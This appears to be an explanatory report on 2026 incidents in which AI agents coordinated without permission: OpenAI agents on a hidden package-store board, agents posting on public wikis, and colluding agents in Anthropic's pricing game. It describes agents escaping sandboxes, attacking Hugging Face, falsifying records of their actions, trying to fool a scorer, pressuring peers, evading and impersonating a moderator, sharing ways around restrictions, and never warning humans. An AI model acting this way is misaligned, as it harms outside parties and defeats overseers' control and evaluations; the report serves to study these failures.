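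A user who asked for a Go version and read only the agent's final message might never see an apology in the repository's commit history. An honest note can also leave out important facts. If it said only that Rust had won a performance test, the user would not learn that the Rust agent had proposed the test because it expected to win. That motive appeared in the agent's reasoning, which the people who ordered Go and TypeScript would have had no obvious reason to read.

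## The message board OpenAI's agents built in July 2026

Anthropic's three coding agents clashed because they had conflicting instructions on the same server. In July 2026, by contrast, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other and began to cooperate. No outside attacker was involved, and nobody had told the agents to look for others. Within days, some were assigning work to other agents and persuading a few to abandon their own tasks.

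OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published an account on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's is in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

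### A request for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 percent of those involved in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these are probably impossible.

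Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they all downloaded software from one package store, where they could see traces of each other's downloads and leave short messages in folder names. Agents had been leaving notes in an earlier version of the store since 12 May, when one asked for a missing file during training. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, which happened to wipe the messages. Some staff had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

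Late on 8 July, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for help and ideas, describing the problem in a few technical abbreviations. A person would have struggled to understand the name, but other agents replied. METR often saw agents understand very terse messages, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

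During those days, agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to internal systems and some private data. Agents also falsified parts of records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

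Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. As far as METR knows, an agent could then have passed by submitting its flag, because OpenAI's scoring program checked nothing else. But the agents thought the program would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had found the flag without solving the task.

They had good reasons to think so. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one, and some agents had found the ExploitGym paper online, which describes such a check. Agents then repeated the belief on the board as fact. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to detect this.

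This was a good-faith error, much like the mistakes that models copied from earlier agents in experiments by Gong and colleagues. It mattered a great deal because it gave agents with different tasks the common problem of deceiving a scorer that none of them had seen. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't watch its own scoring and try again. A group can learn more if some members are willing to submit first.

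### A successor with a larger budget

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task found the board. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. It introduced itself as an exact duplicate with a large budget left, asked for all the notes so far, and promised to give credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. It posted its findings in an encoded file, along with a warning that the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained its flag.

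The newcomer thus got a summary of the board's work and its central mistake from a source it had little reason to doubt. PHASEONE[big] was also poisoned by the board's standards, so it wanted ways to make a flag look legitimate and to erase the evidence that it had already seen one. It decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself.

PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from nearly 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received an assignment that could be traced to PHASEONE[big].

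The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. METR also gives no overall rate at which agents carried out the assignments they received. Even so, this was a lot of influence for an agent nobody had put in charge. Its advantages seem to have been a large budget, inherited notes and a willingness to organise others. It never controlled the board, though, since about nine in ten assignments came from other agents.

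### Recruiters and volunteers

The board's experiments often put the agent that ran them at risk. In one kind, an agent shut down the program it was supposed to attack to see whether an easier copy would replace it. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. In another, an agent about to submit its work left behind an alarm that would report to the board when the scorer ran. A faulty alarm could interrupt the scoring, and even one that worked perfectly didn't help the agent that left it.

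PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take part. This made sense for the group because an agent near the end of its run had less to lose.

One agent urged another to try an action that might permanently crash it. The second agent announced the experiment and never came back, and others soon posted warnings not to repeat it. A more successful recruit, URI23816B, received help from a dozen or more agents and reported the first part of the command that started the scorer.

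EARLY[big] was an odd choice to end its run, because it still had a very large budget. It worried that doing so would help the team but forfeit its own chance. Other agents told it to go ahead, writing "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It eventually agreed, reasoning that its own chance might already be near zero. METR found this case late and could not determine how the experiment ended.

Agent 49903, which had first proposed the alarms, prepared an ambitious version for its own run but removed it minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the risk of failing its task outweighed the small benefit. By then several other agents had tried the idea. METR saw no general pattern of agents free-riding on others' work, so 49903 was probably being cautious rather than planning to let others take the risk.

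### The promise KAM1196A made

KAM1196A agreed to shut down its target program. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial," and "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours.

Another agent, ARVO36861B, then pressed KAM1196A to go ahead. It reminded KAM1196A of its commitment, said KAM1196A had no score to lose because it was poisoned, and claimed that the result would save hundreds of others. The message ended with "please honor commit".

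KAM1196A paused for what it called an "emotional check". The step was irreversible, and its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget. It weighed this against continuity, fairness and the value of the result to many other agents, and decided to keep its promise. METR did not confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment. The investigators also had to piece together ARVO36861B's message from two fragments, and they are not sure they did so correctly.

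The argument can be put as a simple comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that KAM1196A could still pass its own task and $V$ the value of passing. Let $s$ be the chance that the experiment produces useful information and $B$ the value of that information to the others. An agent that cares about the others as much as itself should make the sacrifice if

$$sB > pV$$

In its message, ARVO36861B set $p$ to zero, so that even a small chance of helping hundreds would justify the experiment. But if METR is right about the scorer, an agent with its flag could pass by submitting it. That puts $p$ close to 1 for as long as the agent keeps running, and $B$ close to zero, because the others could also have submitted their flags. ARVO36861B was then asking KAM1196A to give up a task it could pass in exchange for information that nobody needed.

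ARVO36861B probably believed what it wrote, but the message was still manipulation in the sense of pressure, because ARVO36861B had no authority to call off a run that OpenAI had started. Another coordinator was more open about the consequences and told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. KAM1196A had agreed before the message arrived, so the message may only have brought it back to an earlier decision. *Beyond Sycophancy* found that some models hold to an opinion more firmly when told it is their own past judgement, so the appeal to a promise may have been especially effective. Restarting KAM1196A from just before the message arrived, with and without the message, would be a good test. But METR had no access to the model, and OpenAI has blocked its own researchers from accessing it too.

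### How agents justified joining the attack

PHASEONE10841 first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, hoping to open a restricted dataset. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found credentials that other people had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next day it was the first to break in, and a second agent reproduced the break-in. Participation then rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to more than 90 percent. METR's figure covers 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours, and some of them may have taken part only briefly.

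METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each could have several reasons.

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
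| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents thought that the attack might help with their own task. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so direct orders don't seem to explain why most of them joined. But these are only the reasons that agents wrote down. An agent that joined because everyone else had could easily have mentioned the scorer as well. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

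Many agents knew that they were exceeding their task. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It treated the other agents' conduct as a reason to go on, although that conduct did not make the attack any more legitimate.

Another agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. A second agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as crucial authorisation and continued. OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals" they received from each other. It is the clearest example of influence in either account, because the first agent had already written down its objection and received no new facts that addressed it.

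### Refusals and missing warnings

Some agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised that the uploads were malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes others that left the board, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical", and says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Neither account gives the number of refusals. Since more than 90 percent of the 533 established agents joined quickly, at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy. Other agents stayed but limited what they did. One had a key that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either for ethical reasons, but it kept using stolen credentials.

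No agent is known to have warned a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that briefly considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One noted that it had no user to notify. They did not look very hard for a way to report, although they had spent days finding routes to the internet.

Some agents reported problems to the board instead of to the people in charge. When one saw a private key exposed in a log, it posted an urgent call for containment on the board. The board had begun to take those people's place, but its members shared an interest in keeping the attack going.

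### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were now using the same files, accounts and tools, and they developed their own norms to avoid getting in each other's way. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, and VETO to block a proposal.

The agents had interacted for a few days at most, but they sensibly handled one case where a file's owner went missing. A team had prepared a file that only agent B was supposed to write, but the file disappeared and B stopped responding. Agent D had a copy. It considered whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing, then looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency. D announced a countdown to replacing the file and went ahead when no one vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D and stopped writing to the file.

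HOLD was less reliable, since it depended entirely on voluntary compliance and one careless agent could defeat it. When JAN183411, a leading coordinator of the attack, asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, OpenAI reports that they did. But one agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious.

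The norms could also make an action seem permitted when it wasn't. One agent found credentials for a cloud service, noted that no HOLD applied and that nothing on the board forbade using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Even explicit permission on the board would not have authorized the agent to use someone else's credentials, so the lack of a prohibition didn't either.

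A veto did prevent one deception. An agent had access to an email account through a compromised system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was concerned that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving something away), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it. 38148c had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first break-in, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to attacking a company's computers.

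In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, and it went ahead. To see why this was a poor safeguard, suppose that each agent looks at the board once every ten minutes. The chance that a given agent looks during a 40-second window is

$$\frac{40}{600} = \frac{1}{15}$$

Even with ten such agents, the chance that at least one looks is $1-(14/15)^{10}$, or about 50 percent. That agent would still have to understand the proposal, decide to object and post its veto before time ran out, so when silence counts as consent, whoever sets the deadline has most of the control over the outcome.

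### Mailboxes

The board soon became so crowded that a list of its contents took up 14 megabytes. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it to everyone, but nobody ever wrote to it.

Five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same idea, apparently on its own. It told the others how to leave messages in its mailbox, then tried to write to the mailbox of another agent with the same task, but the other agent had no mailbox yet. It replied to 23619E about five hours later and eventually set one up. About eight hours after 23619E had the idea, a third agent created a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth looked at it and made its own, which eventually received 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

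The last step is the earliest clear case METR found of one agent copying a mailbox from another. The earlier mailboxes could have been invented separately. The copying shows that a norm can spread across a group without much persuasion, since an agent searching a huge list needs only to see an alternative.

### Signatures after an impersonation

Anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and accidentally triggered an action. Another agent worried that someone might do the same on purpose.

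An agent called CDA23 then announced that future GO messages would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. At least 19 agents published keys, all between 07:33 and 09:51 that morning. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them CDA23's.

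The signatures worked for agents that checked them. One agent verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones before authorising a change to shared files. Another considered verifying a signature but ran the script without doing so, then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. An impostor could have fooled that agent by using any string of the right length as a signature.

Even a valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key. Nobody had checked the names when agents first claimed them, so an impostor could have published a key under another agent's name before that agent did, then signed messages as that agent. A signature also could not give an agent the right to authorise an attack, and most of the harm came from orders that nobody on the board was entitled to give.

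### Competing explanations

Impossible tasks clearly brought agents to the board. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Compared with the other 700, a never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. This explains why they looked for another way to pass, but not why they would abandon a task to help another agent with a different one.

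OpenAI points to training as an explanation. It trains models to delegate work to subagents and to communicate through an official tool, and it developed the internal model partly to be persistent and good at collaboration. During training, some agents that lacked the tool improvised their own channels, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

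OpenAI believes that this behaviour generalised from multi-agent training. That is plausible, and one of its researchers told METR that the same training might explain why agents treated requests from the board as instructions. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model that lacked this training. Persistence and rewards for cheating were also increasing at the time, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of multi-agent training. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic trains its models the same way, since its agents also coordinated without permission. He would find subagent training a less worrying explanation than the alternative, that models learn to band together as a general strategy for getting things done.

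Some agents showed deference to their peers, most clearly in the GO message and in KAM1196A's wish to obey the collective. Deference explains the rush to join the attack less convincingly. Agents joined after one of them had shown that the break-in worked, and nearly all of them thought it might tell them about the scorer. An agent with no particular respect for its peers might have joined for the same reason.

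The high participation rate is less surprising given which agents were likely to find the board. Anderson, writing before the full reports were available, pointed out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to influence because the board gave them reasons to do what they were already inclined to do. This could also help explain why none of them reported it. The 700 attackers were more than half of the 1,200 agents on the board, but at most 3.5 percent of all those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Neither percentage measures how an ordinary agent with a solvable task would have behaved if someone had placed it on the board.

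Impossible tasks and selection together probably mostly explain which agents took part. Training is the best available explanation for why agents so readily thought to communicate through a shared store, and why they were generous once they had found each other. Deference seems to have mattered most when an agent had stopped in doubt and a peer told it to continue.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in its products. OpenAI is now also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If the explanation above is right, the first measure would keep many agents from ever looking for a board, and the second would help those that found one.

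### What they wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and the investigators describe the motive for the attack differently. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a firmer statement from METR and Redwood Research that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

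The timing supports METR's explanation. Agents could already produce any flag within hours of the first message, two days before the attack, so they did not need to steal flags. In METR's sample of 100, about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. But these motives are hard to separate, because a record of a successful run might contain a legitimate solution and also show what the scorer accepts. Some agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful to share.

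The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the search for solutions a main driver, but also says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

How to prevent a repeat depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could concentrate on keeping answers out of reach. If they wanted to fool the scorer, explaining more clearly how it worked might have removed much of the reason for the attack, though it would also have let them pass by cheating. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't judge how strongly its wording encouraged the belief.

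### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier boards, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how the behaviour arose in training. The claim that it arose from subagent training therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own review. OpenAI also redacted some details of how the internal model was trained and used.

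OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the redactions it points out. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, but no payment. METR also says it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

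METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also warn that its summaries may make the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

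Their understanding changed considerably between visits. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project rather than an agent's name. Their earlier set of transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the messages about the attack, while the final set covers a little over 90 percent of activity on the board. The number of signed messages is fairly certain, because software can check each signature against a published key. The agents' reasons for joining are much less certain, because they depend on one model's interpretation of what another model wrote.

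## The German wiki that agents used as a notice board

The July board was inside OpenAI's own network. Several weeks earlier, other agents had begun leaving each other messages on a public website. No outside attacker took part in this case either, and the agents seem to have come up with the idea themselves.

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen disclosed in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki is based in Graz, Austria, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, although news reports called it a German website.

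### Five questions against the clock

The agents were looking up facts on the web, either in training or in a test. A task usually had five questions, which arrived one at a time. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, when it could search the web and run experiments but did not know the next question. It had only a short time to answer each later question, such as 65 seconds.

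Many of the questions were about obscure statistics, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. An agent that needs five minutes to find such a figure will miss a 65-second deadline. But if another agent has already had the same question and saved the answer, looking it up takes seconds. Saved questions also help, because an agent that knows what others were asked can prepare during the break.

A store of answers also becomes more useful as more agents contribute. Suppose that one agent in ten saves its answer. After $n$ agents have had a question, the chance that at least one has saved the answer is

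$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

This is 41 percent after 5 agents and 88 percent after 20. The figures are invented, but such an effect could help explain why activity on the wiki grew so suddenly.

These questions had answers that agents could find, unlike most of the tasks discussed on the July board, so a tight deadline may be enough to make agents look for unauthorised help. The task was also not a hacking test, and Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that rogue behaviour may therefore not be limited to such tests (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026: *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

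### From lists of links to direct messages

OpenAI's controls were supposed to stop the agents from writing to the web while letting them read it, but the agents found a way to write. Their first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, and their first successful edit to DseWiki was on 24 May. In the early weeks they posted lists of links useful for their tasks. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

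Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They began writing to each other directly, asking for answers and pooling their results. In some posts, they shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June and resumed only on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

The agents used 3,700 different names on DseWiki, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of agents may be higher or lower, since an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

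It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. If agents that used the wiki got more answers right, training would have rewarded them for going there. But agents running on the same model may have thought of the same place independently. When Von Arx and colleagues asked a different model, Kimi K3, which wikis agents might be able to write to, it listed second a program closely related to the one DseWiki runs on. OpenAI could probably settle this by checking whether agents went straight to the wiki or searched for it first.

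### Deleted pages and a false moderator

On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last, and posted a notice telling the others where to look "if this page vanishes". Other agents made backups as well.

The notice was accurate, and it helped the agents that read it while working against the moderator. The agent that wrote it had realized that someone was removing the agents' pages, but treated this as a storage problem rather than a sign that the agents were unwelcome.

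At least one agent also impersonated a moderator. CPO Magazine reports that it used the moderator's username with a lookalike character in place of the letter "e". Around the same time, agents looked unsuccessfully for security holes in the wiki. Olejnik considers this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputes that.

It is unclear why the agent used the false name. If it did so to make other agents obey it as a moderator, this was manipulation by impersonation. It might instead have been trying to fool the people who ran the site, or testing what the software would allow.

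### Sharing answers and misleading readers

Most of the posts that Von Arx and colleagues describe pooled information. Sharing correct answers was collusion, not manipulation, and it would have led OpenAI to overestimate how well the agents could search the web under time pressure.

An agent that honestly shares a wrong answer can still mislead others, because an agent with 65 seconds left can hardly check a saved answer. One agent's mistake could easily spread to many, much as a false belief about the scorer did on the July board. A deliberately false answer would look the same as an honest error in the edit history, but the agents had no obvious reason to deceive each other unless they were competing for a limited number of rewards.

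Reuters' reports on the wiki also don't describe agents pressuring others to give up their own runs, as some coordinators on the July board did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the messages, told Seetharaman and Satter that they resembled the workings of "some sort of underground network". The comparison fits the agents' persistence and secrecy, but they may have kept using the wiki only because it gave them useful answers.

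### What public edits leave out

Von Arx and colleagues recovered most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. They had no access to the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI holds. The edits also don't show agents that copied an answer without posting anything, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many agents cheated this way.

The clearest sign that a post influenced a reader comes from 20 June, when one agent posted a way around a network restriction and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. The second agent probably learned the method from the post, since it was reporting on that specific technique. But it may already have been looking for a way around the restriction, in which case the post only showed it how. Its claim of success could also have been wrong. The GitHub token that agents shared during AISI's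 tests is stronger evidence of influence.

### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. That is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose such a name and models sometimes misstate which company made them. The wiki's public logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

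Visits to the wiki are stronger evidence that people at OpenAI knew, or at least suspected, that their agents had been there. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, one day before the agents stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. It is hard to see why so many people would otherwise take an interest in a dormant Austrian wiki.

Von Arx and colleagues infer from the timing that OpenAI discovered the posts and probably stopped the agents. That is plausible, but the run may also have ended on its own. If OpenAI stepped in, agents still returned in July.

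On 5 September, OpenAI released a statement that removed most of the doubt about who was responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue* (2026) reprints the statement, which refers to a "wiki incident" where "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The statement does not list the sites or confirm the researchers' count of posts.

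### A separate group from the Hugging Face attackers

Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The two groups had different tasks, and the wiki agents were allowed to read the web, while the attackers had to escape from a closed environment to reach it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also told Reuters that the incidents were unrelated.

The dates are weaker evidence than they may seem. Activity on the wiki stopped more than two weeks before the July attack, but agents were already leaving messages in OpenAI's internal package store in May, while the wiki was still in use. The groups may also have run on related models with similar training, in which case they could have learned the same habit without exchanging messages.

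### Why OpenAI did not report it

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the researchers published, and had kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. The June visits suggest that some staff knew much earlier, though the visits don't show what those people told the company's leaders. Four people also said that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false.

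In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki posts as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. It had treated the Hugging Face attack differently because that attack affected the security of OpenAI and others. It acknowledged that it needed to disclose more, and said AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting such incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

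OpenAI is right that the wiki incident was far less serious than the attack, and Reuters described the posts as closer to spam than to hacking. But a general report about agents using the internet in unintended ways would not have shown the wiki's owner who was filling it with messages.

### The cost to other people's websites

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. This is plausible, since undoing 13,000 edits one by one, at ten seconds each, would take 36 hours. Deleting whole pages is faster, but the agents' backups added to the work.

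On 9 September, more than two months after the first visits from OpenAI-linked addresses, Leitner told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not been in touch (*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, 2026). He did not blame the agents, and said that the people and organisations behind them were responsible.

The owner of an open wiki lets strangers edit it, but that is hardly agreement to host answers to an AI company's test. Old hobby sites often depend on one volunteer who may not look at them for weeks, whereas large platforms have staff to deal with abuse. The same neglect leaves outdated software running on these old sites, which agents can use.

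Other people soon found similar messages elsewhere, including on a high-school chemistry wiki from 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. They searched for the same usernames and unusual questions, or for text identical to posts on DseWiki. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers in another group had linked at least 14 sites to agents. Most of those finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

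Larger organisations have had trouble too. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and strained its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the attack was not a successful hack, and that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered and reported the activity.

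## Prices and bargains between agents in shared marketplaces

The agents on DseWiki had to write messages to help each other, but sellers in a marketplace may need only a list of one another's prices. Anthropic found this in a pricing game described in its August 2026 report. Three to eight agents competed as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit.

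When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone paid 10, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would have reduced competition even without an agreement on price. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

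This was collusion, not manipulation, because the sellers didn't deceive each other and the customers would bear the cost. It is less clear that the sellers acted against the wishes of the people they would serve. An owner who asks for maximum profit might welcome higher prices, but price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries.

### Why undercutting doesn't always pay

The game is named after Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who in 1883 described a market in which sellers of identical goods set prices and every customer buys from the cheapest. If two sellers both charge 16, either can take the whole market by charging 15.99. The other then has the same reason to go lower, and the price falls until it reaches cost.

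That reasoning can fail when the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose three sellers charge 16 for something that costs them 10, and 120 customers buy one each per round. Total profit is 720, or 240 per seller. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny earns almost 720 in that round. But if the others respond by permanently selling at cost, it earns nothing afterwards, so it loses 240 in every later round in exchange for a one-time gain of almost 480.

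Let $\Pi$ be the total profit per round at the high price and $n$ the number of sellers. The discount factor $\delta$ is how much a seller values a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Keeping to the high price pays if

$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots) = \frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Three sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875. The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. The game then lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average, so the sellers must expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers. Even eight agents that reprice every hour and expect to be in business next month would easily meet this condition.

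Meeting the condition makes high prices possible but not inevitable, since selling at cost is also stable once everyone does it. If the sellers all know which round is the last, none has a reason to keep its price up in that round. Because they will all cut prices then anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter price cuts in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

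It also matters how quickly sellers notice a price cut. If it takes them $k$ rounds, the condition becomes

$$\delta^{k} \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

With eight sellers and a delay of two rounds, the minimum rises from 0.875 to about 0.935. A public listings board removes the delay by letting sellers see immediately when one of them undercuts the rest, though it also helps shoppers compare prices.

### Agreement, tacit coordination and identical reasoning

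Sellers may charge the same high price because they have agreed to. They may also do so without an agreement, if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit coordination. Agents running on the same model may also reach the same answer independently, as Anthropic's agents did when naming a code branch.

Anthropic presents the pricing game as an example of what can happen when agents behave alike, but similarity can also destroy cooperation. In another of its experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

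In the pricing game, the private messages are clear evidence of agreement. In the games without messages, agents matched prices to the penny through the board, which suggests that they were reacting to each other's prices. But sellers in fierce competition also match prices, though closer to cost. Anthropic doesn't report the prices the agents settled on or the number of games, so the matching alone is weak evidence of collusion.

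Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing the game. If they forced one seller to cut its price for a round, sellers that were coordinating tacitly should retaliate and perhaps later return to the high price. If they hid the board, agents that only reasoned alike should still choose similar prices. If they told the agents that the game had only one round, the threat of retaliation could no longer keep prices high.

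Mixing different models is another useful test. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish, 2024) among the studies of two-agent interactions that had shown language models colluding. But according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the evidence on pricing algorithms came from markets where every seller ran the same algorithm.

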